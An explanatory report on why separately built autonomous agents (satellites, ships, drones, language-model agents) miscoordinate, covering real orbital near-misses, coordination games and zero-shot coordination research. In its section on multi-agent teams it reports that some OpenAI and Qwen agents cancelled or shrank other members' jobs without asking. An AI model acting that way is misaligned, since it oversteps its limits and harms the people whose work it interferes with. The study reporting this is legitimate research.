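# Collision and Escalation Between Autonomous Agents Built by Different Operators in Orbit, at Sea and in the Air

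## What happens when separately built agents share a space

Many satellites, and a growing number of ships and aircraft, now manoeuvre to avoid collisions without waiting for human approval. Software on board or on the ground predicts where nearby traffic will be and changes the vehicle's path if the risk is too high. Companies, space agencies and armed forces mostly build this software for their own fleets, but the fleets share orbits, sea lanes and airspace. When two vehicles meet and their software wasn't designed to work together, they may collide even though both operators wanted to avoid it, or one operator may mistake the other vehicle's manoeuvre for an attack.

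*Stargaze*, SpaceX's description of its satellite-tracking system, reports one such encounter in low Earth orbit in late 2025. A satellite in the company's Starlink internet constellation was due to pass another operator's satellite at a distance of about 9,000 metres, which counts as no risk. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the expected distance fell to about 60 metres. The other satellite's operator had not been sharing an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions over time. SpaceX's system detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite was planning a manoeuvre that brought the estimated risk back to zero.

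This is SpaceX's own account, in a text that promotes its tracking system. SpaceX does not name the other operator or say whether software or a person chose the other satellite's manoeuvre. The other operator also had access to more information than SpaceX did, since SpaceX publishes Starlink's predicted paths every hour. But a predicted path is accurate only if the satellite keeps to its plan, so other operators cannot tell from it whether, when or in which direction the satellite will dodge. If the other operator had also noticed the 60-metre gap and both satellites had moved 500 metres upwards, they would still have passed 60 metres apart. If only one had moved, the gap would have been roughly 500 metres, and if they had moved in opposite directions, it would have been about a kilometre.

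### Agents, operators and conventions

An *agent* here means a vehicle's decision-making system that chooses manoeuvres without a person approving each one. The *operator* is the company, agency or armed force that runs the agent and is responsible for it. Identifying the operator can take some work. In December 2025, a satellite recently launched on a Chinese rocket passed 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX complained publicly that nobody had coordinated with it. According to *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* (Wall, 2025), the launch company CAS Space replied that it had checked its launch window against known objects, and that the pass came nearly 48 hours after the satellites had left its rocket. The rocket had carried nine satellites for several countries, and SpaceX did not specify in its complaint which one it meant.

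Two agents are *independently trained* if their makers developed them separately, by learning or by programming, with no joint testing or agreed conventions. A *convention* is a choice that works only if both sides make it, such as each passing to its own right. Passing to the left would work equally well, so even a skilled developer can't deduce which one the other developer chose.

Starlink and Starling, a swarm of four small NASA satellites, both manoeuvre autonomously. To make them work together, their operators first needed a reliable way to signal which side would move. In the test that followed, Starling used a shared screening service to accept responsibility for moving, then planned and flew the manoeuvre itself. By then the pair no longer counted as independently trained, because their operators had agreed a procedure and tested it.

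OneWeb, another satellite internet company, had no such procedure with SpaceX in spring 2021. The US Space Force predicted that a newly launched OneWeb satellite would pass within about 60 metres of a Starlink satellite, with a 1.3% chance of collision, SpaceNews reported. Both satellites could move, but according to SpaceX's chronology in The Independent's *Elon Musk's SpaceX 'close call' crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*, Starlink satellites manoeuvre twelve hours before the closest approach, and OneWeb needed longer than that to plan. So OneWeb asked SpaceX to switch off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance, SpaceX did, and OneWeb moved its own satellite. Neither company disputes that the avoidance system was switched off, but they disagreed about how serious the risk had been. SpaceX maintained that the probability of collision had already dropped below any level that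 called for a manoeuvre. The satellites passed about 1,100 metres apart.

### Collision and escalation

Vehicles can collide without anyone intending harm. Escalation, when a dispute becomes more serious, begins with how people interpret a movement, and it can happen without the vehicles touching. It is *inadvertent* when the acts that drive it were not meant to make the dispute worse.

Orbit is prone to this because a satellite's approach can look the same whatever its purpose, as Samson (2026) explains in *RPO Activities*. Rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO) are deliberate manoeuvres that bring one spacecraft close to another and keep it there. The approaching satellite may be inspecting its neighbour or eavesdropping on it, or it may be about to jam it, release an object at it or grab it. This makes it hard to interpret incidents such as the one in October 2026, when a Russian satellite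 deliberately closed in on a satellite of the company Iceye, according to Jewett (2026) in *Russian Satellite Maneuvered Within 'Extreme Proximity' of Iceye Satellite, LeoLabs Reports*.

Worry about a collision can turn into a quarrel between states, and an unexplained manoeuvre can be suspected of being a deliberate test. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its crewed space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reports both the complaint and the American reply. China wrote that in the second encounter, in October 2021, the Starlink satellite was manoeuvring continuously and its "manoeuvre strategy was unknown". The United States answered that it had sent no warning because it had estimated no significant probability of collision, and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact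 it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had sent several emails and received no reply. Global Times' *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China's sensibility* (2021) quoted experts who would not rule out that SpaceX was testing China's capabilities and responses in space.

The first encounter, in July, also came close to the double dodge described above. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites from public data, concluded that the Starlink satellite appeared to have made its own small avoidance burn at about the time the station moved, apparently without prior contact between the operators. Neither operator published enough to check this outside reconstruction.

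Hostility can in turn make collisions more likely, though this is hard to document. An operator that fears being followed or targeted has reason to keep its ephemeris private and move without notice, and both habits endanger other satellites nearby. SpaceX (2026), in a report to the US communications regulator, writes that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. Commercial secrecy or neglect, rather than rivalry, could explain some of this. According to SpaceX figures in WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths. Over six months SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. If one of those ended in a collision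 between satellites of rival states, the victim's government would have to decide whether it was an accident, because some anti-satellite weapons also work by manoeuvring up to their target.

### Orbit, sea and air

The same two dangers exist at sea and in the air, where traffic is slower than in orbit, the rules are older and somebody is usually in charge. The main rules at sea are the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that issues *resolution advisories*, which are instructions to climb, descend or hold. The figures below are rough and leave out unusual cases.

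| | Orbit (around 550 km up) | Sea | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | About 10 km/s where orbits cross, up to 15 km/s head-on; a few metres per second or less in a rendezvous | 5 to 20 m/s | Up to about 500 m/s for two airliners head-on; far less for small drones |
| Warning time | Usually days; hours or less after an unannounced manoeuvre | Tens of minutes in open water, a few minutes in a crowded strait | Minutes for a controller; roughly 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory |
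| Ability to stop | None | Yes, though a large ship at speed may need a kilometre or more | None for fixed-wing aircraft; multirotor drones can hover |
| Visibility of the other vehicle | Mostly radar and telescopes on the ground, with gaps of hours; shared ephemerides | Eyesight, radar and radio position broadcasts | Radar and transponders; eyesight in clear weather; small drones are hard to detect |
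| Traffic rules | No general right-of-way rules; a treaty duty of "due regard" | COLREGs | International rules of the air and national airspace rules |
| Who can give orders | Each operator to its own satellites; military trackers only warn | The ship's master; coastal and port authorities in some waters | Air traffic control, though pilots follow a resolution advisory over a controller's instruction |

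The row on stopping matters more than it may seem, because a satellite cannot stop to gain time as a ship can. When a ship's officer cannot make out what another vessel is doing and needs more time to assess the situation, the COLREGs call for slowing down or stopping. A satellite stays up only because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. For a circular orbit the required speed is √(GM/r), where GM is the Earth's gravitational constant and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. At 550 km altitude this is about 7.6 km/s. Cancelling it would take 7.6 km/s of *delta-v*, the change in velocity that a spacecraft can make with its fuel. Satellites in such orbits carry only a small fraction of that, and one that did stop would fall to Earth.

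Within about one orbit, gentle braking puts a satellite ahead of where it would have been, because braking lowers the orbit and a lower orbit takes less time to complete. A small push along the direction of travel shifts the satellite's position along its track by roughly three times the change in velocity multiplied by the time elapsed. A push of one centimetre per second, made twelve hours before a close approach, moves the satellite about 1,300 metres by the time of the approach. The same push moves it about 540 metres if made five hours before, and only about 100 metres if made one hour before.

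Early manoeuvres therefore use little fuel, but they rely on poor forecasts, and some turn out to be unnecessary. Nathan Benz, who managed the Starling experiment at NASA, said that his team occasionally makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Waiting brings better tracking data but requires a larger burn. Two careful operators can weigh this trade-off differently, and such a difference caused much of the trouble between OneWeb and SpaceX.

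The closest a satellite can come to standing still is to stay on its predicted path and let the other operator know. In 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) calculated a collision risk of about 1 in 1,000 between its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus and a Starlink satellite, ten times the level at which it acts. ESA had already confirmed with SpaceX that the Starlink satellite would stay on its predicted path, so it could move Aeolus without worrying that the other satellite would manoeuvre too.

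### Programmed, optimised and learned systems

Most collision-avoidance systems in service did not learn their behaviour. The rule that SpaceX reports to the regulator for Starlink is a fixed threshold, although The Independent called the system "AI-powered" in its account of the OneWeb affair. A satellite manoeuvres when the *probability of collision*, an estimate computed from the predicted paths, their uncertainty and the objects' sizes, exceeds 3 in 10 million, and SpaceX adds some criteria based on distance. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS, the system on most airliners, as a long set of explicit rules. For its successor, ACAS X, they described how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer worked out the best advisory for every situation. This optimisation happens offline, and the aircraft looks up the answer in the finished table it carries.

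A learned controller is typically a neural network that develops its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of following rules someone wrote. Such controllers have begun to operate aircraft and satellites. In 2023 machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified American F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed fighter, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A. In October 2025 a neural network trained in simulation turned a small German research satellite, InnoCube, to face a chosen direction. Neither system had to negotiate right of way with an unfamiliar vehicle, and there is still little evidence of how learned agents do this in real traffic.

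Much of the difficulty is the same whether an agent's behaviour was programmed or learned. Its makers had to assume something about how other vehicles behave, and that assumption may fail for a vehicle they never saw. No agent can settle a convention on its own. The complaint that outsiders cannot follow what the machine is doing also predates learned controllers in orbit. The Independent quotes OneWeb's Chris McLaughlin objecting to Starlink's avoidance system on the grounds that another operator "won't understand what yours is trying to do". Learning makes this problem harder to fix. SpaceX can publish its avoidance threshold in one line, but the operator of a learned controller could at best publish the network or a sample of its behaviour, and retraining might change both.

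### Miscoordination and conflict

Whether two agents can be made to work together depends first on what their operators want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines *miscoordination* as the failure of agents with the same goal to achieve it together. Its plainest example is driving on the left or on the right, where either is safe until drivers following different rules meet. The paper demonstrates a similar clash between language models trained on different countries' road rules. It uses *conflict* for agents whose goals differ but overlap, and counts any outcome that could have been better for one of them at no cost to the other. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes an overfished lake as well as a war, but it excludes pure opposition, where one side can only gain what the other loses. Although the paper is about advanced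 AI, the distinction depends on agents' goals rather than how they were built, so it applies equally to a satellite with a fixed threshold.

Hammond and colleagues treat two self-driving cars on one road as having roughly the same goal, because a crash would harm both far more than either could gain by pushing ahead. Two commercial satellites are in much the same position, since a change in speed of a few centimetres per second can prevent a collision that would destroy both. Still, each operator would prefer the other to spend the fuel and interrupt its work. SpaceX reports some 207,000 manoeuvres in six months and says that, outside special agreements, other satellites moved for its own fewer than 20 times. However, its threshold for manoeuvring is several hundred times stricter than the usual collision probability of 1 in 10,000, so it would move first in most cases even if every other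 operator were willing to move.

Rival armed forces have fewer interests in common, but neither side gains from a war that began with a misread manoeuvre. The harder problem is that an operator may not be able to tell whether it faces miscoordination or hostility, and the two call for different responses. The obvious way to prevent miscoordination is to publish every planned manoeuvre as early as possible. But an operator that suspects that an approaching satellite is following its own has reason to withhold its plans, because a pursuer could use the published ephemeris to keep following.

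## Why two competent agents can fail together

Two drones from different companies might fly straight at each other at the same height, where no rule sets which way they should turn. Each agent can pass to its own right or left. Both companies want both drones to survive, but neither agent can see the other's choice until it is too late to change its own.

| | B passes to its right | B passes to its left |
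|---|---|---|
| **A passes to its right** | Safe | Collision |
| **A passes to its left** | Collision | Safe |

Two of the four outcomes are safe and equally good. Each is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither agent would gain by changing only its own. The difficulty is getting both agents to aim for the same one.

Suppose A's agent believes that B's agent will pass right with probability *q*. Passing right then succeeds with probability *q* and passing left with probability 1 − *q*, so A's agent should pass right if *q* is above one half. Rationality alone doesn't determine *q*, because its correct value depends on what B's agent will do, and B's agent is working out the same thing about A's. If each expects the other to pass right, both are correct to pass right, and the same is true of left. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks a side at random with equal odds, and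 half of all meetings end in a collision.

The two companies already want exactly the same thing, so a shared goal doesn't settle the matter. Making the agents more averse to collisions doesn't settle it either. If a collision is treated as a thousand times worse, the expected harm from each turn rises by the same factor, and the threshold stays at one half.

Skill helps more in games such as chess and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues point out that an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can prepare an agent without knowing whom it will face. In the head-on meeting, neither turn guarantees a result, because the outcome depends on which way the other agent turns. The agents need something outside the game to coordinate them, such as a law, a habit or a message. The COLREGs and the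 rules of the air require ships and aircraft meeting head-on to turn right, but satellites have no equivalent rule.

### Two fleets that pass their own tests

Now suppose each company runs a fleet. Operator A's agents pass right 95% of the time, and operator B's do so 5% of the time. If one agent passes right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, their choices mismatch with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

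| Meeting | Calculation | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 | 9.5% |
| B with B | 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 | 9.5% |
| A with B | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 | 90.5% |

The percentages are invented, and a mismatch may not lead to a collision if the agents have time to notice and correct it. But an operator that tests its agents only against copies of themselves will see the 9.5% mismatch rate and won't learn that the rate is 90.5% with the other operator's agents.

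When two fleets favor opposite sides, making each fleet more consistent increases the mismatches between them. If A's agents pass right 99% of the time and B's pass left 99% of the time, the mismatch rate within each fleet falls to about 2%, but the rate between the fleets rises to about 98%. In this symmetrical example, the two rates always add up to 100%. Traffic statistics may not reveal the problem. If each fleet keeps to its preferred side 95% of the time and one meeting in a hundred is with the other fleet, operator A's overall mismatch rate is 10.3% instead of 9.5%.

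Learning can produce such fleets without anyone choosing a side. In *self-play*, an agent trains and tests with a copy of itself. An agent that starts out passing right 51% of the time does slightly better by passing right more often, because its copy also favors the right. Training strengthens this preference until the agent nearly always passes right. If it had started at 49%, it would have learned to pass left. Two developers using the same method could therefore end up with opposite conventions about half the time. They can detect the mismatch by testing with *cross-play*, which pairs agents trained separately.

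### American and Indian rules on one road

Hammond and colleagues staged a clash of this kind with language models. They further trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on driving rules. One learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of moving left. GPT-4 wrote the training questions and answers, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In each simulation, the two models drove cars on a two-lane road while an ambulance approached from behind. A vision model described the scene in words, and the driving models replied with actions such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A run counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

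The pair with opposite rules failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for a pair of GPT-3.5 models without the extra training.

Chance does not plausibly explain a difference this large. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 62% to 88% for the specialised pair and 1% to 17% for the unspecialised pair. The cause is less certain, because the specialised models had both extra training and conflicting rules. Narrow extra training alone might have made them worse at clearing a road. Pairing two American-trained models, and two Indian-trained ones, would have separated these explanations, but the only comparison was with the unspecialised pair. The conflicting rules are still the more likely cause, since one car moving right and one moving left will block both lanes.

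The researchers also chose the conflict themselves, so the 77.5% doesn't estimate how often vehicles would fail in traffic. They caution that such a simple experiment may not reflect vehicles with complex sensors or continuous control. The experiment does support the existence of the failure, because each model had learned a rule that works in its own country, and the rules did not work together. American and Indian satellites do meet in orbit, unlike the two countries' cars, which rarely meet on the road.

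### Identical agents in a narrow street

Running the same software on every vehicle would prevent clashes between fleets, but two vehicles could still fail to coordinate when they need to do different things. In a street too narrow for two cars, one has to pull in and wait while the other drives through. If both cars run the same software and see mirror images of the same scene, both will wait or both will go.

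*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of self-driving cars from a single company getting stuck in front of each other at narrow intersections without traffic lights and in parking lots. One such incident, shown in a 2024 video, inspired a test in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). Two Waymo cars hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers, who usually go first, but it produced a deadlock between the two Waymos. These incidents show that the failure occurs outside simulations, but not how often identical cars resolve such encounters without trouble.

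Qi and colleagues reduce the problem to two robots standing between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. Robots of different design may pick the same bay by chance, but identical robots facing an identical choice are bound to, however good their software is. Two satellites that both dodge upwards have the same problem. Qi and colleagues propose delaying the choice until the other robot's movement gives a clue.

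Identical agents can break a deadlock by choosing at random, if they have time to try more than once. When two identical cars each toss a coin to decide whether to wait or go, half the time one waits and the other goes. The chance that they are still stuck is one in eight after three tosses and below one in a thousand after ten. Stationary cars have time for a few failed attempts, but a satellite may get only one or two, because hours can pass before new tracking data shows what the other satellite did.

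Another way out is to give the agents something that tells them apart. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports on groups of 16 language-model agents, each with one job to submit to either of two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B two. In one version, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups that ran GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, all 16 agents chose A. The ten that A turned away all switched to B, and the eight that B turned away all went back to A.

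In a later test, nine agents remained and could have finished eight jobs between them. The agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 all went to server A in each of 24 trials, so A served six and B served none. Ezaki and colleagues then gave agents numbers, without any instructions for using them. When the numbers within a group were distinct instead of identical, agents running two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread out over both servers and finished more jobs. The overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed, but the agents in a group no longer all made the same choice at once.

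Every tracked satellite has a catalogue number, so it would be easy to write a rule such as "the satellite with the higher number moves". But the rule would work only if both operators had adopted it and, as with other conventions, a newcomer might not have.

### Zero-shot coordination

Researchers call the general problem of coordinating with a partner never met in training *zero-shot coordination*. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which training method developers should all use if they build agents separately and cannot agree on the agents' strategies. One of their examples was self-driving cars made by several firms.

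A game with ten levers illustrates the problem. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. All the levers look alike, so the strangers can only guess, which earns 0.1 points on average. Now suppose a match on one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. Guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11 on average, so both strangers should pull the 0.9 lever, which they can each identify because it is the only one that differs. Self-play never teaches this, because an agent practising with its own copy can always settle on one of the levers worth 1 point.

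Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, stops an agent from settling on arbitrary choices with its copy. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when strategies π₁ and π₂ play together. The objective in self-play is to maximise J(π₁, π₂). In Other-Play, it is to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers but cannot move the odd one. If an agent always pulls the third lever, its partner usually pulls a different one, so the agent learns to prefer the odd lever.

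The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. The top score is 25. Shuffling the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used this as their relabelling. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random starting point. Agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with separately trained agents from the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

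Other-Play raised the cross-play average to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. Training agents to predict whether a card was playable raised it to 17.65 on its own, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. Twenty people from a board-game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second.

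Other-Play would not help the two drones avoid each other, though. Left and right are mirror images, so the relabelled partner turns right half the time, and whichever way a drone turns, it fails half the time. The method helps only if there is a slightly worse option that both sides can recognise, like the 0.9 lever. Stopping might be such an option for a multirotor drone, but not for a satellite.

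Ties also cause problems in less symmetrical games. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that several strategies can be equally good by Other-Play's measure and still be incompatible with each other. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that it solves the formal version of the problem. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal version did not capture the intended problem.

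Other-Play also assumes that every developer has agreed to use it, but two satellite operators with no agreements between them have not agreed on a training method. When developers do all use it, it seems fairly robust to differences in how they program it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, programmed it in 22 slightly different ways and kept the 11 versions that played competently. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers tested only one game and one method.

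### Do more capable agents coordinate better?

Language models might do better, since they can reason about a partner in words. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light as a signal, with no penalty, or remove the wall between them so that Bob can see the animal, with a 5-point penalty. Removing the wall guarantees the pair 5 points. Using the light gives a higher expected score only if Bob has more than a 75% chance of reading it correctly.

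With no agreed code for whether "light on" means cat or dog, Alice should pay to remove the wall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code over the other, but still chose "light on" for cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on = dog" to be the "natural convention". As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but it became far more willing to gamble when it learned that its partner was another copy of itself, and removed the wall only about 5% of the time.

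Both models had reasons for their choices, and so did the models that clashed in another game, where two players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would work if everyone followed it. Adding a short shared instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions led the agents to remove the wall consistently in the cat-and-dog game. It also made them too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention during play.

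Newer systems are much better at working with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs. Each agent had two hours to write a strategy for a game. It was told to do well with independently developed partners, but could test its strategy only in self-play. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen that two cooks share, agents from ordinary self-play training scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with separately trained ones. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 and 137, respectively. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and scored higher than any earlier method had even among its own agents.

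Chirra and colleagues attribute the change from Hayler's results to stronger models and to the chance to revise. The instructions also mattered. When they asked the same models to maximize their self-play score instead, the more capable models scored higher but also had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The two drone fleets fit the same pattern. A more skilled agent does better at whatever its developer tests, but if the developer tests it against copies of itself, it can become a worse partner for everyone else.

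Even the strongest models did better when given written conventions. In Hanabi, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points when paired with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. When the model was given a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

These results are encouraging for agents that resemble the ones in the study. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned from much of the same human writing, which may give them similar expectations of what a partner will do. A satellite that follows a fixed avoidance threshold lacks this shared background. The games were also simulated and fully cooperative, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

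### One agent for everyone, or one each

In most of these games the partners share a single score, but operators that share an orbit or a strait have partly separate interests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a group of people with a team in which each person had their own agent. It tested up to five language models on 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends or travellers sharing an order or a booking. Nobody could have everything they asked for, but reasonable compromises existed.

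The results below are for teams whose agents could message each other. The budget and code queue results show the value of the finished work as a share of the best achievable. The clinic results show the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Claude Opus 5: separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent | Claude Sonnet 5: separate agents |
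|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one member of the group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Without a message channel, teams did far worse on the computing budget, reaching 7% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

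A message channel did not always help. In the clinic, silent teams did at least as well as talking teams with four of the five models, probably because all the agents could read and write the same patient notes. In the shared orders and bookings, messages often arrived too late. The request reached the agent that placed the final order in at least 94% of cases, but in only 47% to 67% did that agent have the message in view when it committed.

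In large teams, by contrast, most members did nothing. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some OpenAI and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other members' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well even when some of its members lose out.

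None of this involved vehicles, and office software allows hours to recover from the kind of mistake that would destroy a satellite. The comparison also favours the single agent because it sees everyone's requests at once. Air traffic control is in a roughly similar position with aircraft.

Paliskara and colleagues found ways to close the gap. Clear booking instructions raised the clinic teams to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, above the single agent. When they reran failed order and booking cases with Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 46% of cases with no changes, and in 73% when a software check blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. Both remedies require someone who can set rules for every agent in the shared system, and no one has that authority over the satellites of rival states.

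## Avoiding a collision without an agreement

An agent must avoid colliding with another operator's vehicle even if nobody has set rules for them both. Engineers have developed several methods that need only what the agent can observe. Each relies on an assumption about how the other vehicle will behave, rather than on an agreement.

### Taking half the manoeuvre each

Many avoidance methods for robots build on the *velocity obstacle*, which Fiorini and Shiller introduced in *Motion planning in dynamic environments using velocity obstacles*. It is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other vehicle kept its present course. To compute it, agent A needs its own position p_A and velocity v_A, the same for vehicle B, and the size of both. For round vehicles with radii r_A and r_B, a velocity v_A is forbidden if at some future time *t*

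|(p_B − p_A) − (v_A − v_B)*t*| < r_A + r_B.

On a chart of possible velocities, the forbidden ones form a wedge with its tip at B's velocity. The agent picks a velocity outside the wedge, usually the one that leads most directly to its goal, and repeats the calculation after a short interval.

This works well around obstacles that don't react, but two agents that both use it can swing back and forth. Suppose two drones are flying head-on, will meet in ten seconds, and need to pass 40 metres apart. Their sideways velocities must then differ by 4 m/s. Each drone treats the other as passive and makes the whole 4 m/s change itself, so the gap opens twice as fast as necessary. At the next calculation, each detects the other moving out of the way and calculates that its own original course is now safe. Both return to their original courses and are again on a collision course. If they recalculate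 every second, they still get 40 metres apart by the ninth second, but they waste energy and fly erratic paths that are hard for others to predict.

*Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) proposes a remedy in which each agent makes half the change needed to avoid a collision. Agent A may switch from its current velocity v_A to a new velocity v′ only if 2v′ − v_A lies outside the velocity obstacle, meaning that a change twice as large would have avoided the collision even if the other agent kept its velocity. The paper proves that two agents following this rule neither collide nor oscillate, provided they pass each other on the same side. It also proves that they will choose the same side if each makes the smallest permitted change to its current velocity, because the geometry is symmetrical and if A's smallest change is *u*,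 B's is −*u*.

In a perfectly head-on meeting, however, the smallest course change that avoids a collision is the same size to the left and to the right, so the agents face the coordination game again. When the meeting is almost head-on, small measurement errors could make the change to the left look smaller to one agent and the change to the right look smaller to the other.

A later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), simplifies the calculation. Let *u* be the smallest change in the relative velocity v_A − v_B that avoids a collision within a chosen time, and let *n* be a vector of length one in the same direction. Agent A may then choose any velocity *v* for which

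(*v* − (v_A + ½*u*)) · *n* ≥ 0.

Agent A must change its velocity by at least half of *u* in the direction of *u*. Each neighbour adds one such condition, and the agent chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one among those that satisfy every condition.

Both methods rely on the other agent to make its half of the change. In the drone example, each agent plans to contribute 2 m/s of the required 4. If B's agent does nothing, A's 2 m/s opens a gap of only 20 metres in ten seconds, half of what is needed. Recalculating helps, because A's agent will notice that a collision is still coming and make half of the remaining change. With a second decision after five seconds, the drones pass 30 metres apart. With a decision every second, they pass almost exactly 40 metres apart. The half-share rule can therefore work with an unresponsive partner if the agent gets many chances to correct itself,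 as a drone does, but a satellite may get only one or two.

Van den Berg and colleagues extended their proofs to unequal shares, such as 80% and 20%, as long as the shares add up to the whole change needed to avoid a collision. But two agents with no prior arrangement have no way to agree on the split. If each expects the other to make the whole change, neither changes course, and if each makes the whole change, they can oscillate.

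Sometimes vehicles can't share the work of avoiding a collision equally. An aircraft gliding to a forced landing can't detour far to avoid others. In *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026), software protects such an aircraft's path and instructs the surrounding traffic to move. It found workable instructions for all 575 conflicts in simulations based on real traffic around Washington, D.C. The method works only if the other aircraft receive the instructions and obey them. Tekaslan and colleagues also point out that ORCA was designed for vehicles that can move in any direction, which ships and fixed-wing aircraft cannot do.

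### Preparing for the worst

An agent can avoid relying on the other vehicle's cooperation by preparing for everything that vehicle could do. One way is to use the other vehicle's current position, velocity and physical limits to calculate its *reachable set*, which is every position it could reach by a given time. If it can accelerate at up to *a* in any direction, then after time *t* it must be within ½*at*² of where it would have been at constant velocity. At 2 m/s², that distance is 1 metre after one second, 25 metres after five and 100 metres after ten. A path that stays outside the reachable set at every moment, with enough room for the size of both vehicles, is safe whatever the other vehicle does within those limits.

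*Control barrier functions* apply similar reasoning to each command. The designer defines a safety margin *h*, such as the distance between two robots beyond the minimum they must keep. The software then adjusts the robot's commands as little as possible to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and it can never fall below zero. The guarantee holds if the robot starts with a positive margin and always has some command available that satisfies the condition.

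The condition also depends on the other robot's movement. With a margin of 10 metres and γ = 0.5 per second, the two robots may close at no more than 5 m/s. If the other robot is known to be standing still, ours can approach at 5 m/s. If the other might approach at 3 m/s, ours is limited to 2 m/s. If it might approach at 6 m/s, ours has to back away at 1 m/s, even if the other robot never moves. Designers can avoid this by having each robot satisfy half of the condition, but then they are relying on the other robot's cooperation again.

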